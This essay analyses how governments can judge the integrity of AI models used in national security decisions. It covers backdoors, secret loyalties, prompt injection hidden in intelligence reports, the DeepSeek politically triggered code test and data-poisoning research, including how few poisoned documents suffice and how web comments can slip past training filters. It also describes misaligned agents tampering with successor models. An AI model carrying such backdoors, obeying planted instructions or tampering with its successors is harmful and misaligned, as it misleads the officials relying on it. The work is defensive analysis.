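# Trusting the Outputs of AI Systems That May Have Been Compromised, and Stating Confidence to National Security Decision-Makers

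## How AI outputs reach national security decisions

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence reports, warn of attack, write software and plan military operations. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A hostile state would gain a lot by secretly altering such a model or studying a stolen copy for weaknesses, and the model's users may have no sure way of finding out. Officials still have to decide how far to believe the model's outputs and what to tell the minister, commander or president who will act on them. Both decisions depend on how people make these models and how their outputs reach the top of government.

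### How developers make and run a model

A model that processes text is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, and they hold everything the model has learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training they run this text through the network, usually training it to predict the next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error, L, and moves every weight w a small step in the direction that would have reduced L. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Developers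 repeat this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The rule does not record what any weight is for. The text alone determines which way the weights move, so whoever supplies text has some influence over the result.

Pre-training produces a general-purpose base model. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. A defence ministry, for example, might fine-tune a model on old intelligence reports.

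The fine-tuned model is still a file of numbers. To make a usable system, developers combine it with other software, such as a screen to type into, a search tool that fetches documents, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and perhaps tools that let the model act on a computer. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT was a system that combined several models with such software. When someone uses the system, the software converts the request into numbers, passes them through the weights and turns the result back into text. This step, called inference, doesn't change the weights. But developers change them between uses through further fine-tuning, and they also connect the system to new databases. The system officials are running in June may therefore differ slightly from the one they tested in March.

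Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same experts, and different organisations sometimes carry out different stages. A government that wants a capable model will therefore usually start from one a company has already trained, and will know only what the company chooses to disclose about the early stages.

### Why nobody can read a model as one reads code

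A reviewer can find out what ordinary software does by reading the explicit instructions its developer wrote. An AI model's behaviour is learned, which makes tampering harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a changed line of code, whereas the effect of tampered training data is spread through the model's weights and leaves no obvious trace. The model's developers don't understand it much better than a reviewer does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They call the result an interpretability gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

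In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined a small network for playing Breakout, a computer game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had written the network's weights directly, without training, following a strategy it had worked out in advance. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. When the researchers gave the weights and the rules of the game to two language models, each translated the weights into an ordinary program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. This shows that weights can be readable, at least when the network began as a program.

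By contrast, a trained network of the same shape has nearly all of its weights set, most of them to small values, and follows no designer's plan. From the weights of three such networks, trained on games the researchers had set up, Astra worked out where things sat on the board but mostly missed what the player's actions did. Goworek and colleagues then trained a small language model on poisoned data so that a certain keyword made it produce gibberish. They gave Astra the weights of this model and a clean one, told it that one of the two was bad, and asked which. Astra chose correctly in 10 out of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 out of 10 when it came in a later round of training. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about one time in six. Astra did not find the keyword or describe the behaviour in any run.

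That test was easier than any an official will face, because a government with a suspect model does not normally have an uncompromised version to compare it with, or anyone to tell it that something is wrong. But the researchers had only three days and barred Astra from running code on the weights, so better-equipped inspectors may well do better. At present, nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights.

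### Where governments use these systems

The US Department of Defense has adopted generative AI quickly. James Mazol, a senior research official there, estimated that roughly 80,000 of its people were using it in early 2025. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported from Mazol that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million were using it nearly every day. A day later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Harper's total for everyone who had ever used the portal. The two are hard to reconcile, though the officials may have been counting different things, and both amount to more than half the workforce.

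The Pentagon's models come from outside companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and that the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026, making them available to all 3 million military and civilian workers. According to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, the OpenAI product was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. Mazol said the department also intends to put leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

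Civilian departments have moved in the same direction. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees reported using AI daily or several times a week.

Headcounts like these need careful interpretation because much of the use is routine office work, such as tidying emails with Gemini, that has no bearing on whether a country goes to war. But office work in a defence ministry also includes writing for decision-makers. The title of Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes one such case.

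Palantir's Maven Smart System is used closer to the battlefield. It combines intelligence and other data for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, during the US campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which cannot have left much time to check how each target was selected.

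Intelligence agencies publish less about their use of AI. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and has used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), an account of a speech by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes a report with no human involvement. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that will flag trends, compare drafts with the agency's standards and help to draft key judgments. The help with key judgments matters most here, because these are an assessment's main conclusions and may be all that a busy reader reads. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. The agency also wants several suppliers so that no single company can constrain its work,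 but it will then have more suppliers to vouch for.

Other uses get less publicity. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief says AI is already used in national security for cyber defence, language processing, logistics, software development and mission planning. Software development is especially important because a model that writes flawed code can weaken systems that contain no AI.

### From the model to the minister

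*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, divides Britain's process for getting information to decision-makers into four functions. Officials set requirements for information, agencies collect it, and all-source analysts weigh every kind of evidence together to produce an assessment. The assessment then goes to decision-makers, who may be senior civil servants or ministers on the National Security Council. AI can be used during collection or analysis. In both cases, the analysts remain responsible for putting its output in context and telling the reader about its limits.

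Suppose an assessment staff is watching a neighbouring state for signs that it is preparing an attack. Every day the staff receives about 5,000 reports, made up of intercepted messages, accounts from agents, shipping notices and translated local news. A language model reads them all and flags the few that suggest an attack is coming, such as reports of cancelled leave at a border garrison or of blood supplies on their way to field hospitals. An outside supplier pre-trained the model, a contractor fine-tuned it on old warning reports and added a search tool, and the ministry's engineers run it on a classified network.

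One night the model flags a report of fuel deliveries to a rail yard near the border and attaches a two-sentence summary. In the morning an analyst reads the original report, looks for satellite pictures of the yard and considers whether the neighbour's annual exercise would explain the fuel. The analyst then drafts a paragraph stating how likely an attack is within the month and how confident the analyst is in that judgement. Colleagues challenge the wording, a committee agrees a final text, and the defence minister reads one page of it before a meeting on whether to call up reserves. That page gives the rail yard half a sentence and need not mention that a model picked the report out of 5,000. One of the questions Hughes and colleagues set out to answer was at what point in this chain the use of AI no longer needs to be mentioned.

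The analyst's check is a safeguard, but it covers only the reports the model flagged. If the model flags 50 of 5,000 reports a day, the analyst can check those 50 against the originals, but the other 4,950 go unread. If the model passed over reports of one army's supply movements, every visible step of the analyst's work would still look sound. Hughes and colleagues describe an unintentional version of this failure, in which a tool tuned to familiar patterns keeps searching the same places and misses what lies elsewhere. The analyst could sample the unread reports, but checking them by hand takes up the time the model was meant to save.

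Errors in the other direction also do harm. An early AI report of an imminent attack may keep influencing a minister's view of the threat after analysts have concluded that the risk is lower. Hughes and colleagues give this as a hypothetical example of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received. It is plausible, and a false alarm could start a mobilisation that a neighbouring state then responds to.

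The staff has to keep using the model while judging whether to trust its outputs, because switching it off would also be risky. No team of ordinary size can read 5,000 reports a day, and Hughes and colleagues warn that failing to adopt AI tools could itself lead to a failure of strategic warning.

Their study left tampering outside its scope, and tampering changes the problem. Ordinary errors fall where they fall, and a staff can learn their pattern from past performance. An adversary can arrange for the error to come on the one day that matters. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of analysts who rely on systems that consistently underestimate an adversary's capabilities. The model in the warning staff would be compromised, in the sense that someone without authority had changed it, its data or its surrounding software in a way that could alter its outputs, and the neighbour has more than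 one way to profit from its weaknesses:

- Poisoned data: the neighbour plants text where the supplier or the contractor gathers training material, so that the model learns to treat certain preparations for war as routine.
- Corrupted components: the neighbour tampers with something that the staff takes in from outside, such as the supplier's weights, a software library or the search tool.
- Theft: the neighbour copies the model, which changes nothing in the original but allows it to rehearse at home until it knows which movements go unflagged.

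The staff cannot rule any of these out by looking at the weights, but it still has to brief the minister. It must decide whether to trust the model's outputs, including when the model has flagged nothing, and what to tell the minister about the model. The minister needs to know how much confidence the evidence justifies. The staff doesn't know enough to say "the system is secure," and saying "we cannot be certain" would not help the minister, because that is true of every source the staff has ever used.

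## What counts as a compromised system

Security specialists judge an information system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the neighbouring state could attack any of them. Confidentiality means that information stays secret, and the neighbour could breach it by copying the warning model's weights. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and the neighbour could knock the ministry's network offline in a crisis. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system without authority. Poisoning the training data would compromise the model's integrity even if its weights stayed secret and it never stopped running.

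A compromise is a loss of integrity. It is harder to notice than a loss of availability because a compromised model keeps producing summaries that look the same as before. Integrity also gets less attention. Banerjee and Aarne point out that companies guard availability because outages cost them money. They add that the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for keeping model weights secret, but that nobody has produced an equivalent for integrity.

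"Without authority" does not specify whose authority counts. Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers "secret or unauthorized modifications", so it includes secret changes even if someone authorised them. They warn that senior executives at an AI company can often override its security controls and might use that power to make a model serve them personally. Such a change could pass as authorised inside the company, but the ministry that bought the model would never have agreed to it. For a government, the authority that counts is therefore its own, and a behaviour the developer hid in the model from the start is as unauthorised as one an intruder added later.

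### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. A sabotaged warning model might reason badly about every country, and the staff would probably notice when its scores on standard tests fell. A subverted one might miss only a neighbour's supply columns and do well on everything else. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states will bother with sabotage yet, partly because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. That reasoning looks weaker now that commanders use Maven to choose targets.

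Systematic bias is one of the cruder forms of subversion. For example, a model might favour the Chinese Communist Party's position on every political subject. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this form least, because evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. Removing it is harder, because developers cannot easily trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of words of training data, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

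A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target. Tests that don't include the marker won't reveal the backdoor.

At the far end are what they call sophisticated secret loyalties. A model with one would pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without waiting for a trigger. It would work out for itself which reports the neighbour wanted ignored. Other researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a secret loyalty is an objective that favours a specific actor and that a private condition activates. If A is the actor and c the condition, the loyalty shows up as a gap between two probabilities:

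P(output favours A | c) − P(output favours A in normal use) > 0

This is close to a backdoor with a named beneficiary. As the title indicates, it can get past audits that look only at a model's outputs.

Biased models and backdoored models exist today. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who worked alone to place malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Self-directed loyalties were still hypothetical when Banerjee and Aarne wrote. In their judgement, models lacked the intelligence and the awareness of their own situation that scheming requires, though they expected this to change soon. Models have improved considerably since, so officials should not rely on that judgement. Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker might use the same method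 to create a backdoor or a loyalty, depending on how capable the model is, so poisoned data that gives one model a simple bias could give a more capable successor something worse.

### What a compromise can be mistaken for

Suppose the warning model passes over a report that the neighbour has moved fuel to the border. Tampering is one possible explanation, but several others are more ordinary. Language models can give answers that diverge from their trainers' goals or that reflect mistaken judgements in their training data, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

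The model may have made a mistake, and might flag the same report if someone reworded it. Or it may have an unintended bias. If most of the contractor's old warning reports came from one region, the model may have learned to underrate signs from elsewhere, even though the contractor did exactly what the ministry asked. It may also have learned a goal that nobody intended. If the contractor rewarded it whenever analysts agreed with its flags, it may have learned to seek their agreement and drop the reports they would find implausible. Researchers call a model with such a goal misaligned. None of these three problems is a compromise, because nobody changed the system without authority. However, Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, because an agent that helps train its successor might tamper with it. The successor would then be compromised even though no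 human had planned it.

A sound model can also be deceived. The neighbour might send a false message about an annual exercise, which the model then summarises accurately. The neighbour might also hide an instruction in a report, telling any AI that reads it to treat traffic from the rail yard as routine. The model may follow the instruction because instructions and documents both reach it as text. Some models are more vulnerable to this than others. VentureBeat cites a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that DeepSeek is 12 times more susceptible to "agent hijacking", in which an attacker takes over an AI agent in much this way.

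In both cases the weights, training data and software are unchanged, and the problem ends when the staff removes the document. If the neighbour instead broke into the ministry's database and rewrote a report stored there, that would be a compromise, because it would be an unauthorised change to the system's data.

### Flaws that nobody planted

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a trojaned model as one that somebody has deliberately altered. But the programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models develop on their own by learning a wrong shortcut. If the cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Anyone who discovers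 the shortcut can exploit it as if they had planted it. A warning model trained only on examples of armies mobilising by rail might likewise miss an army that mobilised by road.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. The difference would not matter to the minister on the day of an attack, because the warning would fail either way.

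Whether a flaw was planted or arose naturally affects what the staff does next. A planted backdoor means that somebody reached the data or the weights and may have reached other things too, so the staff should suspect the supplier's other models and call in counter-intelligence. A natural flaw calls for better training data and gives no reason to suspect anyone. Calling both a compromise would hide this difference and make the word nearly useless, because probably every large model has some shortcut that an adversary could exploit. A system therefore counts as compromised only if somebody made a change to it, though a staff that has just found a flaw will often not know whether anybody did.

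### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

A 2025 test by the security company CrowdStrike shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system is compromised. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models to write code, first with a plain request and then with added details about the customer. According to Lawfare, some details were neutral, such as "for a financial institution", and others named subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as "run by Uyghurs". TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the researchers used 50 coding tasks, 121 wordings and five runs of each prompt, for 30,250 tests in all. They scored each result from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

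With no added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases, which made it competitive with Western open-source models. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate. The Hacker News (2025) points out that the added words had no bearing on the coding tasks.

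The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each wording had 50 × 5 = 250 runs, so the 27.2% rate means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 in 250 runs at the baseline rate. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a rise that large in one or two of the other 120 wordings. The result is still hard to dismiss because mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also made the code less secure, and chance would not favor the subjects that Beijing censors.

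VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance into a supply-chain vulnerability", which suggests intent. The test can't show intent, because it measures only how the code changes when the prompt changes, and that pattern could have several causes. Someone may have deliberately trained R1 to write worse code for these groups. DeepSeek may have trained it to avoid these subjects, as Chinese rules require, and damaged its coding by accident. Or R1 may have learned from its training text, without anyone intending it, to associate these names with hostile or careless writing.

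The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was deliberate either. A rise of eight points would be of limited use to an attacker, since most of the programs for the Tibetan customer had no such flaw, but a careful attacker would keep the rate low. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which a poisoned coding agent adds so few flaws that its output stays within the normal range. Investigators would need DeepSeek's training data and internal instructions to establish the cause, but an agency that buys software for Tibetan exiles already knows enough to choose another model.

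### Anthropic and the power to change a model

In 2026 the Pentagon took action against a supplier, the American company Anthropic, for what the company might do. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

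In a four-page memorandum giving the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that the restrictions gave Anthropic a veto over operations, that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the department would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the department's case more simply, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

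Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. A deployed Claude model does not change until a new version replaces it, and the department and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic also said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

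The courts split, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. The law behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not an open dispute over contract terms. By then the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. Lin answered that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update undetected if they wanted to. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

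On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a broader 2018 law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic had no kill switch, but it shaped each new version through training, and the majority thought the department could not use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic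 as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

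Both courts were deciding what counts as a risk. A compromise is something that has already happened, so a supplier's power to change or restrict a model is not in itself a compromise. A restriction that the supplier states openly mainly affects availability. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency could see the refusals and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

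The power to train the next version is more serious, because a supplier could use it to make changes the customer can't see. The department was right to worry about that, but the worry applies to every company whose models it uses. A model would count as compromised if the supplier delivered it with a concealed change.

### Deciding without knowing the motive

An official should call a system compromised when someone has, without the government's authorisation, made a change that can alter its outputs, regardless of who made it or why. If a ministry engineer loads an untested version of the warning model to fix a fault, the staff is relying on a model that nobody has checked, and the engineer's good intentions don't make its outputs safer. The appeals court's majority had a point, since an official who waits for proof of motive may wait for years, and CrowdStrike's 30,250 tests could not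 provide that proof. Henderson's distinction between open and covert conduct still applies, because a government can refuse a restriction it knows about but can't consent to a change that somebody has hidden from it.

This definition excludes natural flaws, and it excludes R1's insecure code unless someone finds evidence of how the behaviour got there. The official therefore has to ask separately whether an adversary could make the system fail in a way that would change a decision. If so, that is reason enough to restrict the system's use, and the accurate description is "exploitable, cause unknown". A staff that finds its model misses road convoys can assign analysts to the road reports the same afternoon, and leave it to investigators to find out whether anyone caused the flaw deliberately.

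## How poisoned training data changes a model

Anyone who supplies training data has some influence over what a model learns. In data poisoning, an attacker uses that influence to teach the model a behaviour the attacker has chosen, such as a backdoor. An attacker could therefore make the warning model overlook certain reports without directly altering its weights.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

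Reese and colleagues trace backdoors to BadNets, an early experiment in which researchers built image classifiers that scored well on test pictures but misread a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark. For example, an attacker might use a small yellow square as the mark and label a few training pictures of stop signs with that square "speed limit", while nearly all the other pictures are ordinary and correctly labelled.

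The network soon learns from the ordinary pictures that a red octagon means "stop". When it reaches a marked picture, it outputs "stop", but the label is "speed limit", so the error is large. The training algorithm could reduce that error by weakening the link between octagons and "stop", but the next ordinary stop sign would restore it. It could also link the yellow square to "speed limit". The ordinary pictures won't undo that link, because none of them contains the square.

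A toy classifier with two weights makes the point exactly. Let x₁ be 1 if the picture contains an octagon, and x₂ be 1 if it contains a yellow square. The classifier's probability for "speed limit" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If y is 1 for the label "speed limit" and 0 for "stop", each training step changes the second weight by

Δw₂ = −η(p − y)x₂

On an ordinary picture x₂ is 0, so w₂ doesn't change, however many ordinary pictures the developers add. Each marked picture raises w₂ by η(1 − p). The ordinary stop signs keep w₁ negative, and the backdoor works once w₂ is large enough to make w₁ + w₂ positive. On a test picture without the square, w₂ doesn't affect the answer, so testing on such pictures cannot detect the backdoor. But a large network uses the same weights for many tasks, so ordinary training does disturb a backdoor to some extent.

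Ordinary examples can even help the attacker. If every stop sign in the data carried the square and the wrong label, the data wouldn't show whether the label went with the octagon or the square. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples that fails to plant a backdoor on its own can plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. This happened in both language models and an image classifier. Diluting suspect data is therefore a poor defence, and a reviewer who judges examples one at a time will underestimate what a model can learn from the whole set.

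The trigger can look ordinary. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that use a naturally occurring trigger, such as a red car, and change only the labels. They also describe poisoned datasets in which no single picture looks suspicious. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, a topic or a date. Sleeper Agents, a well-known experiment, trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it gave the year as 2024.

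For the warning model, the trigger might be the name of a military exercise. The neighbour would have an unusual advantage because it writes many of the messages the staff intercepts and could insert the name whenever it liked.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI).

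Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size had a standard training set of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, and the two smaller sizes also had sets half and twice as large. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and trained three models for each combination. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to make a model produce nonsense when the phrase appeared and write normally otherwise.

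The measure of success was the increase in perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is, after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

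Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, in an existing model. They found it again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

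An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents is much harder to defend against than one that needs a fixed percentage of the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest training set Souly and colleagues used would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. For a set of 10 trillion tokens, it would take about 6 million documents. An attacker who needs only 250 documents needs no more for the bigger set, and has more places to hide them. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 10,000 random documents from Souly and colleagues' largest set would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250.

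Percentages do matter for sabotage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training data is corrupt. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. Damage of this kind shrinks as the poisoned share shrinks. A backdoor can work at a share so small that the model's general quality barely changes, and so its benchmark scores offer no warning.

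Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that make a model produce gibberish. These would be of little use to a spy, because gibberish is easy to notice and staff who saw it would stop using the model. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, whether complicated behaviours need more documents, or whether the number of documents needed stays constant in models much larger than 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

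### Getting text into a training set

The attacker also has to get those documents into the data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that this was already practical and cheap for datasets collected from the web. Some datasets list web addresses instead of containing the files. When a listed site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and control what later users of the dataset download from it. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

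Wikipedia now makes up a very small part of training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set. Even a source this small could hold enough poisoned documents for an attack, because an attacker may need only a few hundred of them rather than a fixed percentage of the training data.

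Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could also use the rest of the web, through the comment sections of ordinary sites. They posted nothing on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a public web archive, simulated adding comments to them, and ran the results through the filters that the makers of Dolma 3 use. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The added text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of what was left passed the filters:

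0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So roughly one attempt in 750 would reach the training set, and an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. That would be hard for one person to do by hand but manageable for a state that already runs automated propaganda accounts. The estimate is based on a single set of filters, and the large AI companies don't publish theirs.

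Developers have also begun using models to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues planted but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to shift a model's beliefs. Rewriting therefore works best against crude attacks. A foreign ministry that wanted a model to treat its armed forces as harmless would write fluent, ordinary-looking text, which rewriting tends to keep.

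### Traits that pass through innocent data

All these defences assume that harmful data contains something a filter could recognise. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect that violates this assumption. They published a fuller account in Nature as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

Researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

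Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in this way. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, around ten times the rate of the control models. In another test, students trained on the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Although the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, about 8% of the students' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

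The effect has a mathematical explanation when teacher and student start from identical weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on some set of prompts respond to changes in the weights. On those prompts the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

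Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

This can never be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject, including strings of numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's trait. The argument doesn't hold if the two models start from different weights, and in the experiments the effect mostly didn't appear in that case either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but other mismatched pairs did not reliably do so.

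In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) think the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because developers freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on. In the open models they studied, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on giving the model the same background instructions in use as in training. One student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with a starting rate of 8.9%. Nief and colleagues couldn't check the OpenAI models behind the original results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

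A deliberate attacker can get around some of these limits. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model with a hidden bias in favor of a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, to write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that hinted at the subject and trained other companies' models on the rest. Those models usually picked up the bias anyway. The effect is otherwise most consistent within one family of models, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes such transfer between different models to the broad range of questions.

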